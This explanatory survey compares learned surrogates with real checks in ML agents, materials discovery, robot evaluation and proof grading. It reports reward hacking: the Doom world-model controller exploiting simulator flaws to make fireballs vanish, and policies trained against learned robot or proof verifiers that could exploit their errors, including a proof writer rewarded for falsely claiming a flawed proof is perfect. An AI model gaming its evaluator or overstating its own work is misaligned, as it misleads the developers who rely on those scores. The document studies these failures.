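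DSWorld makes the same choice based on how long an operation takes. It runs quick operations, such as inspecting a table, and simulates slow ones, such as training a model. Yang and colleagues report that this made reinforcement learning for data-science agents about 14 times as fast. However, DSWorld has no confidence score to trigger a real training run when a simulated result is doubtful, and the steps it simulates are the ones whose results would take longest to check.

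### ForeCritic: predicting only the winner

ForeCritic, which Lee and colleagues also released in October 2026, takes the same input as ForeAgent's judge and gives the probability that each program would win. It doesn't predict any output. Unlike the judge, it learned from 5,000 of the pairs that Zheng and colleagues had labelled with real test results.

On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the winner 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the same model before training. Validation scores pick the winner 72.2% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues had taken as an indirect limit on prediction without execution. ForeCritic could exceed this limit because it learned from the hidden test scores, which an agent never sees during its search.

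The 79.4% probably overstates how well ForeCritic would judge an agent's new programs. All the pairs come from the same 895 programs, so a program in the test set has often appeared in training with a different opponent. A model can learn that a certain program usually wins and apply this to new pairs. The accuracy falls with the number of familiar programs (the first two rows follow from the published figures):

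| Programs in the pair that ForeCritic saw in training | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,442 | 81.5% |
| One | 5,495 | 77.7% |
| Neither | 501 | 71.5% |

Lee and colleagues argue that the 501 new pairs are harder, because the untrained model also did worse on them, at 48.1%. But that model was close to guessing on all the pairs, so its score is a poor measure of difficulty. The 71.5% is a better guide to the accuracy an agent can expect, because an agent's programs are always new. It is well above the prompted judge's 61.5%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

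All 26 tasks appeared in ForeCritic's training. The researchers also tested it on 91 pairs of programs that ForeAgent had written for ten tasks, nine of them new to ForeCritic. They presented each pair in both orders. ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. On 22 of the 91 pairs, ForeCritic changed its choice when the order was reversed.

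ForeCritic has a low ECE of 0.025 on the large test set, so its probabilities are suitable for a confidence gate. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate accepts 72% of the verdicts, and 87% of those are right. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts 38%, and 95% of those are right. On the programs from ForeAgent, a threshold of 0.7 accepts only half of the verdicts, and 80% of those are right. A developer who sets the threshold on familiar programs would therefore get more errors than expected among the accepted verdicts on new ones.

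### What happens to an agent with a weak selector

Lee and colleagues then put ForeCritic into three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced every execution during the search, so the agent ran only the program it was about to submit, with up to two repairs. In ForeAgent, it replaced the language-model judge. For comparison, the researchers did the same with Jev, a general-purpose decision model that picks the right program only 56.0% of the time:

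| Agent | Average score: original | Average score: Jev | Average score: ForeCritic | Minutes per task: original | Minutes per task: Jev | Minutes per task: ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 53 | 12 | 12 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 62 | 14 | 8 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 69 | 35 | 15 |

ForeCritic made the agents 4.4 to 7.5 times as fast with little or no loss in the average score. Jev also saved a lot of time, especially in AIDE and ML-Master, but lowered the average score of all three agents. Skipping executions is enough to make an agent fast, but how much quality it loses depends on the selector's accuracy.

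These averages are only a rough guide, because each one comes from a single run on each of ten tasks and the tasks use different measures. On three of the tasks a lower score is better, so a drop in the average can include an improvement. The pattern across three agents is plausible, but the size of the losses means little.

A weak selector can't easily make up for its errors by looking at more programs. Lee and colleagues show this with an idealized model in which the programs' true quality and the selector's scores both follow bell curves. If the selector picks the better of two programs with probability p, the correlation between its scores and the true quality is:

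ρ = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

An accuracy of 61.5% gives a correlation (ρ) of 0.35, and 79.4% gives 0.80. The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring program is ρ times a perfect selector's gain from the same number of programs. With eight programs, a perfect selector gains 1.42 standard deviations over the average program, so the selector with 79.4% accuracy gains 0.80 × 1.42 = 1.14. The selector with 61.5% accuracy gains only 0.50, and it would need 907 programs to gain 1.14.

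### Should a surrogate predict the run or the decision?

Lee and colleagues argue that an agent choosing between programs shouldn't simulate the runs. Suppose that, given the task description and the code, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. The best possible selector always picks A and is right 70% of the time. A selector that first simulates both runs might pick A in only 80% of such cases, which would make it right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time.

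In general, if η₁ and η₂ are the two programs' chances of winning and the selector picks them with probabilities π₁ and π₂, then:

chance of being right = π₁η₁ + π₂η₂ ≤ max(η₁, η₂)

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so a selector can't pass this limit, however much detail it simulates. The theorem assumes that the selector gathers no new evidence, so once the task and code are fixed, its prediction must be independent of the actual result. A trial run on part of the data would break this assumption.

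Foster and colleagues tested how well a language model selects programs with and without new evidence. Their agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step, and a language model without special training compares them in a knockout tournament, using the scores of earlier programs as a guide. In the version with new evidence, another agent first runs small pilot experiments. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score after 24 hours was 0.684 with random selection, 0.711 with the tournament alone and 0.729 with pilots added. The pilots slowed the agent down at first but raised its score by the end. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, not counting the extra execution time.

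The theorem limits what a simulator can add, but a simulator can also do harm. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the simulator always picks the worse program. Each run prints eleven yes/no results, one of which is the reward. Program A earns the reward with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. The other ten are progress messages unrelated to quality, and each is a "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

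Now suppose that the simulator has only one adjustable number per program, which it must use for all eleven results. Training it to make the logs as likely as possible sets this number to the average rate of "yes":

- Program A: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16
- Program B: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85

The simulator therefore predicts that B will earn the reward more often, and a selector that relies on it always chooses B. The same model trained on the reward alone would predict 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, so the selector would choose A. Real logs are similarly imbalanced, since a few tokens give the score and hundreds report progress.

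A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so it need not mix up the score and the progress messages. An experiment by Ko and colleagues suggests that this kind of harm is small in practice. They trained one version of MLE-World on the full output and another on only the validation score and whether a submission file appeared. Among programs for which every version gave a score, the full version's prediction was within 10% of the real score 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the score-only version. But the full version was much better at recognizing which programs would produce a score. It gave one for 89.5% of the programs that really did, compared with 77.0% for the score-only version.

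Other evidence does favour predicting the decision. DSWorld's simulator, trained on about 8,000 logged steps, identifies the type of error correctly 92.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for an untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. But this training barely helps it pick the better of two working programs. On the program pairs from Zheng and colleagues, it is right 51.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the untrained model.

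### When predicted output helps

An agent does more than choose between finished programs. It also revises them, and for this a predicted error message could be useful. Ko and colleagues tested this by stopping their agents at about 150 points in the search and comparing what happened next with different information. The table gives the average share of human entries that the resulting program beat, counting a program that failed as zero:

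| Next step | Without output | With predicted output | With real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among four programs | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Revise one program three times | 10.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Merge four programs into one | 14.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |

Predicted output helped in every row, but only the gain from merging (6.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9) is clearly larger than the noise. With predicted output, 49% of merged programs produced a valid submission, compared with 37% without it.

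Surprisingly, real output did no better than predicted output. The experiment is too small to show that they are equally good, since the uncertainty for revising a program runs from 7 points in favour of the prediction to 6 points in favour of the real output. Even so, MLE-World's predicted output was still helpful to read, despite its errors.

This finding is compatible with the theorem, which only compares a simulator with an ideal selector. The model that writes the programs, a Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, is far from ideal. MLE-World has learned from half a million runs which mistakes cause which errors, and its predictions give the agent some of that knowledge. A mismatch between two array sizes may be visible in the code, but the agent can only fix it after something points it out.

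The theorem also concerns choosing between existing programs. A selector like ForeCritic gives the agent one probability, which is enough for that choice. To write a better program, the agent needs information about what is wrong with the current one, which a single probability doesn't provide.

The two sides also studied different programs. ForeCritic's training pairs contain only programs that ran successfully, so predicting errors would not have helped in judging them. But most programs that an agent writes during a search fail, and MLE-World's predictions are useful mainly for spotting those failures. In another test at the same stopping points, Ko and colleagues found that a random choice among four candidates beat 10.9% of human entries. Discarding the candidates that MLE-World predicted would fail raised this to 16.4%. Ranking the rest by predicted score added only 0.7 points, which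 is within the noise.

A selector trained only on working programs may underestimate the risk of a crash. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the program more likely to win is the worse choice. One program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and zero otherwise. The second program wins slightly more often, but its average score is only 0.31. An agent could avoid this problem by using a simulator to discard likely failures and a selector like ForeCritic to choose among the rest.

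Nobody has yet compared the two approaches under the same conditions. ForeCritic learned from the winners of real runs, whereas DSWorld's simulator learned from logs of individual steps, so the gap between 79.4% and 51.8% reflects the training data as well as the prediction target. A fair test would train two copies of one base model on the same set of executed programs, one on the logs and the other on the winners, and then try each in the same agent.

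Most of the agent trials are also too small to be conclusive. Zheng and colleagues used five tasks with three runs each, Lee and colleagues used ten tasks with one run each, and Ko and colleagues used 17 tasks with three runs each. The largest trial, by Foster and colleagues, used 20 tasks with ten runs each and found the smallest speed-up. With either of their selectors, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it reached in 24 hours without one.

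## Neural networks in place of physical simulations and robot trials

Surrogates for physical tests differ in how much they predict, just as MLE-World predicts everything a program would print and ForeCritic predicts only which program would win. In the search for new materials, researchers train a neural network to predict one number, the energy of a crystal, then run the real calculation on the best candidates. In robotics, they train a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would see, then judge the video.

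### Screening crystals before the real calculation

Chemists looking for new materials need to know whether a proposed crystal would be stable or break down into other compounds. They compare its energy per atom with that of every mixture of known compounds that has the same overall composition. If no mixture has a lower energy, the crystal counts as stable. The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull, and a new stable crystal lies below the old hull.

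These energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), which uses an approximate form of quantum mechanics to calculate the energy of a material's electrons. DFT is the real check here, but its computing time rises steeply with the number of electrons, so nobody can run it on a billion candidates.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate called GNoME to choose which crystals to evaluate with DFT. GNoME is a set of neural networks that treat a crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and a link between atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. Ten networks predicted each candidate's energy, and the researchers took the median. They kept candidates with a predicted energy up to 50 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom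 above the hull, because a stricter threshold would have discarded too many stable crystals. They ran DFT on these candidates, added the results to the training data, and trained new networks for the next round.

GNoME's hit rate, the share of DFT calculations that confirmed a stable crystal, rose from under 6% to over 80% in six rounds. At 6%, finding 100 stable crystals takes about 1,700 calculations, and at 80% it takes 125. Over the same rounds, GNoME's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom.

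In a second search, GNoME used only the chemical formula, and the hit rate rose from under 3% to 33%. But the researchers tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula, so each success still took roughly 300 attempted calculations.

The hit rate doesn't measure how many stable crystals GNoME missed, because the researchers didn't run DFT on the candidates it rejected. GNoME's false positives did little harm beyond wasting DFT calculations, because a crystal had to pass DFT to enter the list of discoveries. When a coding agent is trained with a surrogate as its only reward, no such check catches the surrogate's false positives.

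### What the discoveries were worth

Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with the materials in an existing database. Many of these had lower-energy competitors among the other discoveries, so 381,000 remained stable when the comparison included the new crystals. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals.

DFT is itself an approximation of experiment, and some versions are more accurate than others. Merchant and colleagues used a fast version for the search, then rechecked some of the results with a more accurate one that takes about five times as long. Of the crystals with two or three elements, 84% were still stable, as were 86.8% of the tested crystals with four. So about one in seven of the rechecked crystals passed the fast version but failed the more accurate one.

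Other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals in the laboratory. This is good evidence that the search can find real materials, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts to make the others.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined the published crystals as experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Their main objection is that DFT calculates energies at absolute zero, where it can find a slight advantage in giving two similar metals separate positions in the crystal. Such metals usually mix at random at the temperatures where chemists make these materials.

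One of their examples is TbSmSeO₂, a predicted compound in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. If the two metals mix completely at random, the standard formula for mixing entropy lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per metal atom, or about 60 meV at 1,000 kelvin. Terbium and samarium make up two of every five atoms in the compound, so the reduction is about 24 meV per atom. That is more than twice GNoME's average error, and the DFT calculation leaves it out. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025) also describes disorder as a common feature of real materials at realistic temperatures.

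A better surrogate wouldn't have fixed this problem, because GNoME learned from DFT energies.

The two sides also disagree about novelty. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structural prototypes, or basic arrangements of atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structure types, usually after allowing similar metals to mix. Ten entries are too few to settle this. The count of 45,500 implies that at least 12% of the crystals have new prototypes, and at 12%, a random sample of ten would contain none about 28% of the time. But the count is probably too high, because artificial ordering can make a known structure look new.

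About 5% of the database's entries (18,138) contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements too scarce for almost any application.

A later dispute concerns duplicate entries in GNoME. In *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, Anosova lists GNoME among the databases with entries whose numbers are identical after rounding. Critics have called for the GNoME paper to be retracted, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a forum repost of a magazine article. Duplicates reduce the number of discoveries but don't affect whether a given crystal is stable.

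Experiments could settle many of these questions, but they are slow. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) reports that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, attempted 58 target materials in 17 days and made 41 of them. At that pace, it would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 crystals.

### Predicting how atoms move

Predicting a crystal's stability requires only one energy for that crystal, but other properties depend on how its atoms move. A solid battery electrolyte, for example, is only useful if ions can travel through it quickly. To simulate this, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. With the 2-femtosecond steps that Merchant and colleagues used, simulating 100 picoseconds of motion takes 50,000 rounds of DFT.

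A learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts these energies and forces. It is a learned simulator because it supplies each step of the motion, not just a final verdict. Researchers used to train a separate potential for each material. Merchant and colleagues instead trained a general one on the calculations from the GNoME search and used it to identify fast ion conductors among 623 compositions absent from its training data. Its classification errors fell steadily as they added training data.

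They also tested how well potentials work in unfamiliar conditions. They trained one potential from scratch on a material at 400 kelvin and tested it at 1,000 kelvin, where the atoms move into arrangements that are rare at the lower temperature. A potential first trained on the GNoME data did much better in this test, even when both were trained on more than 1,000 examples of the material.

General potentials are now a standard tool. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* reports that one of them, MACE-MP-0, is nearly as accurate as DFT. Researchers still combine the two methods. For example, *Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database* (2025) used both a MACE potential and DFT to look for battery materials. A potential can simulate atoms at high temperature for longer than is usually practical with DFT, but it inherits DFT's errors.

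### Testing robot policies in generated video

The real check for a robot policy is a trial on a physical robot. A person has to arrange the objects, watch the attempt and reset the scene, and some tests are too dangerous to run.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) replaces the robot's surroundings with a video model. The model is Veo 2, a text-to-video generator, trained further on recordings of robots. It takes the robot's planned movements and a real image of the scene, then generates what four cameras would show. The policy plans its next movements from the generated images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or failure.

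The policies controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The researchers compared eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on real robots. Including further tests in altered scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions in nearly the right order, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

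To measure ranking errors, the researchers take each policy and find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. They record the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of these others, then average the results over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It has swapped the second and third policies, whose real rates differ by 0.10, so the ranking error is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.07. This error does not reflect that all three predictions are far too low.

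A developer could therefore use this simulator to choose the better of two policies, but not to decide whether a policy is reliable enough to release.

The researchers also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to the scenes, then built the same scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, with a ranking error of 0.06. These figures are rough estimates because they compare only a handful of conditions. Every policy did badly when the task involved an unfamiliar object, which made the policies hard to rank.

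The simulator is least reliable when the robot touches objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. These errors affect the part of a task that usually decides success, since a robot can reach the right place and still fail to grip the object. The eight-second limit also excludes longer tasks. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

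Generated video is particularly useful for safety tests. In one simulated scene, a robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand near the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The simulator can therefore find real faults, but the researchers don't report how many it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

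### When a model also judges the video

Having people score every video is slow, so some developers use another model as the judge, which adds a second source of error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, cites a test by the developers of GE-Sim 2.0, who ran one judge on both recorded and generated video of the same tasks. The judge's accuracy differed by eight points between the two, which the developers attribute to flaws in the generated video. The survey found no measurement of the judge's errors on generated video for two other systems, WorldEval and WorldGym.

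A small number of real trials can correct the average error. SureSim, another method in the survey, runs some scenes both in simulation and on the robot, then shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference. If a policy succeeds in 40% of all simulated trials, and its success rate in the paired scenes is 12 percentage points higher on the real robot than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 52%. Wan and colleagues point out that this correction applies to one fixed policy. After more training, the policy may behave differently and the simulator may make different errors, so the developer would have to measure the difference again.

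Researchers know much less about what happens when a policy trains against a learned robot verifier. One encouraging result comes from RECAP, a method that trains a robot policy using a learned model of how well an attempt is going. It more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate on the hardest household tasks. The learned model had data from the policy's own attempts and from human corrections, so it wasn't evaluating entirely unfamiliar behaviour.

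Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit different robot verifiers. Developers usually report robustness only for their own system. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a policy before and after training with both the verifier used as the reward and a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. If the training verifier's score rises by 30 points and the panel's by 10, only a third of the improvement appears in the panel's score. This comparison would catch errors peculiar to the training verifier, but not errors that all the verifiers share.

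### An agent that found the flaws in a simulated game

A video game experiment shows how badly such training can go wrong. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a game based on Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

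The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely on these predictions before testing it in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from shooting. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that players can't extinguish fireballs in the real game. The second network had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for the unusual movements the controller discovered. The controller also had access to that network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find.

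Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by adding randomness. Their network predicts a range of possible next images, and a setting called temperature controls how often the simulation picks an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
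| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the real score was higher than the simulated one and well above the 750 needed to solve the game. The added randomness made tricks that exploited the simulation less dependable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At 1.30, the simulation became so difficult that the controller learned less.

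The failure at 0.10 has a simpler cause than exploitation. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller got a high score without having to learn to dodge.

Choosing the temperature by simulated score would have led to 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game, so finding the best setting required real games. Randomness also didn't correct the network's mistakes, and the right amount may differ between games.

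### Short simulated runs from real states

Another remedy is to limit how long the policy spends in the simulation, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and small errors accumulate. If a simulator has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has an 86% chance of getting 15 steps in a row right, a 13% chance for 200 steps, and less than a 1% chance for 500.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) starts each simulated run from a state that the policy has reached in the real environment. The program stores every state the policy reaches there, and several networks learn to predict what happens next. The program then picks stored states at random, simulates a few steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. A randomly chosen network predicts each step, so the policy can't rely on the errors of any single network. The policy then returns to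 the real environment to collect more states, which also update the networks' training data.

The best length depends on two errors. Very short runs keep the policy close to states that an older version of it chose, while longer runs give the simulator more chances to be wrong. Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy's real return, meaning its total reward over time, can fall below the estimate from these mixed runs. After combining two of its terms, the limit is:

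largest shortfall = 2r × [γᵏ × p / (1 − γ)² + k × m / (1 − γ)]

Here k is the number of simulated steps, r is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. p is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and m is the simulator's error per step. As k grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Adding another step lowers the total as long as γᵏ × p exceeds m. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.050 and m = 0.045, the best length is 11 steps. If m is at least as large as p, the best length is zero.

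In an earlier version of their proof, the researchers assumed the worst about how fast the simulator's error grows as the policy changes, and the recommended number of simulated steps was always zero. They then measured the error and found that it grew more slowly when the simulator had more training data. This measurement is the justification for using the simulator.

On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the method took 300,000 steps in the original environment to match what a leading method without a learned simulator achieved in 3 million. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method worked best when runs in the learned simulator were gradually lengthened from 1 step to 15. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, even though the learned simulator was still fairly accurate at that length, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

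The researchers also checked whether the policy exploited the learned simulator. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the simulator closely matched its returns in the original environment, and across all the tasks the simulator tended to underestimate them. In the Doom experiment, by contrast, the learned simulator overestimated returns at low temperatures. However, the original environment here was MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a physical robot. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the idea by estimating where the simulator is reliable and adapting the simulated runs accordingly.

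Short simulated runs are harder to use when the only verdict comes at the end of a task. In Hopper, the policy receives a reward at every step, and the training method also learns to estimate the rewards that would come after the simulated run stops. A coding agent that submits a patch after 50 commands gets no reward before then, so a simulated run of five commands would usually end without a verdict. The developer would have to train another model to estimate the chance of success from that point, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's errors too.

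## Language-model graders in place of formal proof checking

A proof checker's result is more dependable than a density functional theory calculation, which only approximates a real crystal, or a single robot trial, since a robot that succeeds once may fail on the next. Running the checker also usually takes little computation. Developers train language models to grade proofs mainly because mathematicians write in prose, which a proof checker can't read.

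### Checking a formal proof

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean works in two stages. A large program called the elaborator turns the code people write into a much simpler logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Mistakes in the elaborator can't make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel rejects any faulty step.

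The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independently written checkers, because these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker that is itself formally verified. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

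The largest formal proofs give an idea of the most time and memory that checking can take. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, or about 37 thread-hours. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine, which ran out of memory. He needed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

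Most formal proofs are far shorter, and checking them takes little enough computation to allow large searches. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Goedel-Prover, a model that writes Lean proofs, tried up to 25,600 candidates for its hardest problems.

### Translating a written proof

Translating a proof into a form that a computer can check used to take years. Thomas Hales announced a project in 2003 to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and finished it in 2014. In a later project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key theorem in Lean, according to Tan.

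Language models have made formalization much faster. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Taylor and a colleague used them to formalize two of their papers within a month in early 2026. Taylor had taken about ten hours of Lean classes, which was enough for him to check that the models had formalized the results correctly.

The time and amount of code needed to formalize large projects still vary widely. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalize and verify the solution. For a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, OpenAI had a written version on September 9, 2026 and finished the Lean version 37 days later, according to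 an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or around 2,100 lines per page.

A proof already written in Lean doesn't need a surrogate, because the Lean kernel can check it more reliably with little computation. A single important result written in prose may not need one either, because formalizing it may be practical. Formalizing the Navier–Stokes solution took only about a fifth as long as finding it.

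Training is different because it needs so many verdicts. If formalizing a written proof took just ten minutes, the 128,000 verdicts of the training run described earlier would take over 21,000 hours. Failed translations would also be hard to interpret, because the written proof may be wrong or the translator may have been unable to formalize a correct one.

A developer can avoid translation by training the policy to write Lean from the start, as the Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover teams did. This now works well on competition problems. In January 2026, Liu announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that an open-source agent had formally solved all 12 problems from a leading undergraduate competition. A grader of written proofs is more useful in fields where Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions, or when the developer wants proofs that people can read.

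### DeepSeekMath-V2: learning to mark proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade written proofs, then used its grades to train a model that writes proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). The verifier learned from mathematicians' grades rather than from the proof checker Lean, so it predicts the grade an expert would give, even when the expert would miss an error.

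The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of competitions. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs for them. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to generally sound proofs with small errors or gaps, and 0 to fundamentally flawed ones.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives one of the same three marks. In training, its reward was:

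reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

A verifier earns 0 whether it gives full marks to a flawed proof or no marks to a perfect one, so the reward penalizes false positives and false negatives equally. A developer more worried about false positives could penalize them more heavily.

This reward also depends only on the mark, so a verifier could earn it by inventing a fault in a proof that was flawed for some other reason. To prevent this, experts rated the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

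The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's marks stayed the same. Some of the rise may not reflect better analyses, because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

### Paying the policy to admit its mistakes

The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, including a mark. The verifier's mark for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how closely the policy's own mark matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. If that rating is perfect, the rewards are:

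| Verifier's mark | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that can't solve a problem earns more by admitting it than by claiming success, so it has a reason to look for faults and fix them before it submits the proof. But the reward measures honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the proof contains a fatal error that the verifier misses, the policy earns 0.76 for giving itself the 0 it deserves and 1.00 for claiming the proof is perfect.

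As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the marking. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every fault they reported. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a mark of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

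Repeated grading works well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain error, 64 analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. At 1% per analysis, the chance falls to 47%, and if the verifier never detects the error, more analyses don't help. When every analysis misses the error, the procedure labels the flawed proof as perfect, which trains the next verifier to accept that kind of error.

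### The results and what they leave unmeasured

For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and graded each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones in up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 gradings. Mathematicians marked the top proof for each problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
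| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Independent experts marked the proofs, so this is strong evidence that a learned grader can train a policy to write good proofs. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier marked the proofs, which favours a policy trained to satisfy it.

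Each proof of the 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings. For the other four problems, the policy usually identified the real faults in its own proof. That is encouraging, but four flawed proofs are too few to estimate how often the verifier accepts a wrong one. Shao and colleagues criticize ordinary language models for their high false positive rates but don't publish one for their own verifier.

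The missing figure matters most for research problems, where most attempts fail. If only a tenth of a policy's proofs are correct, and a grader accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, a third of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

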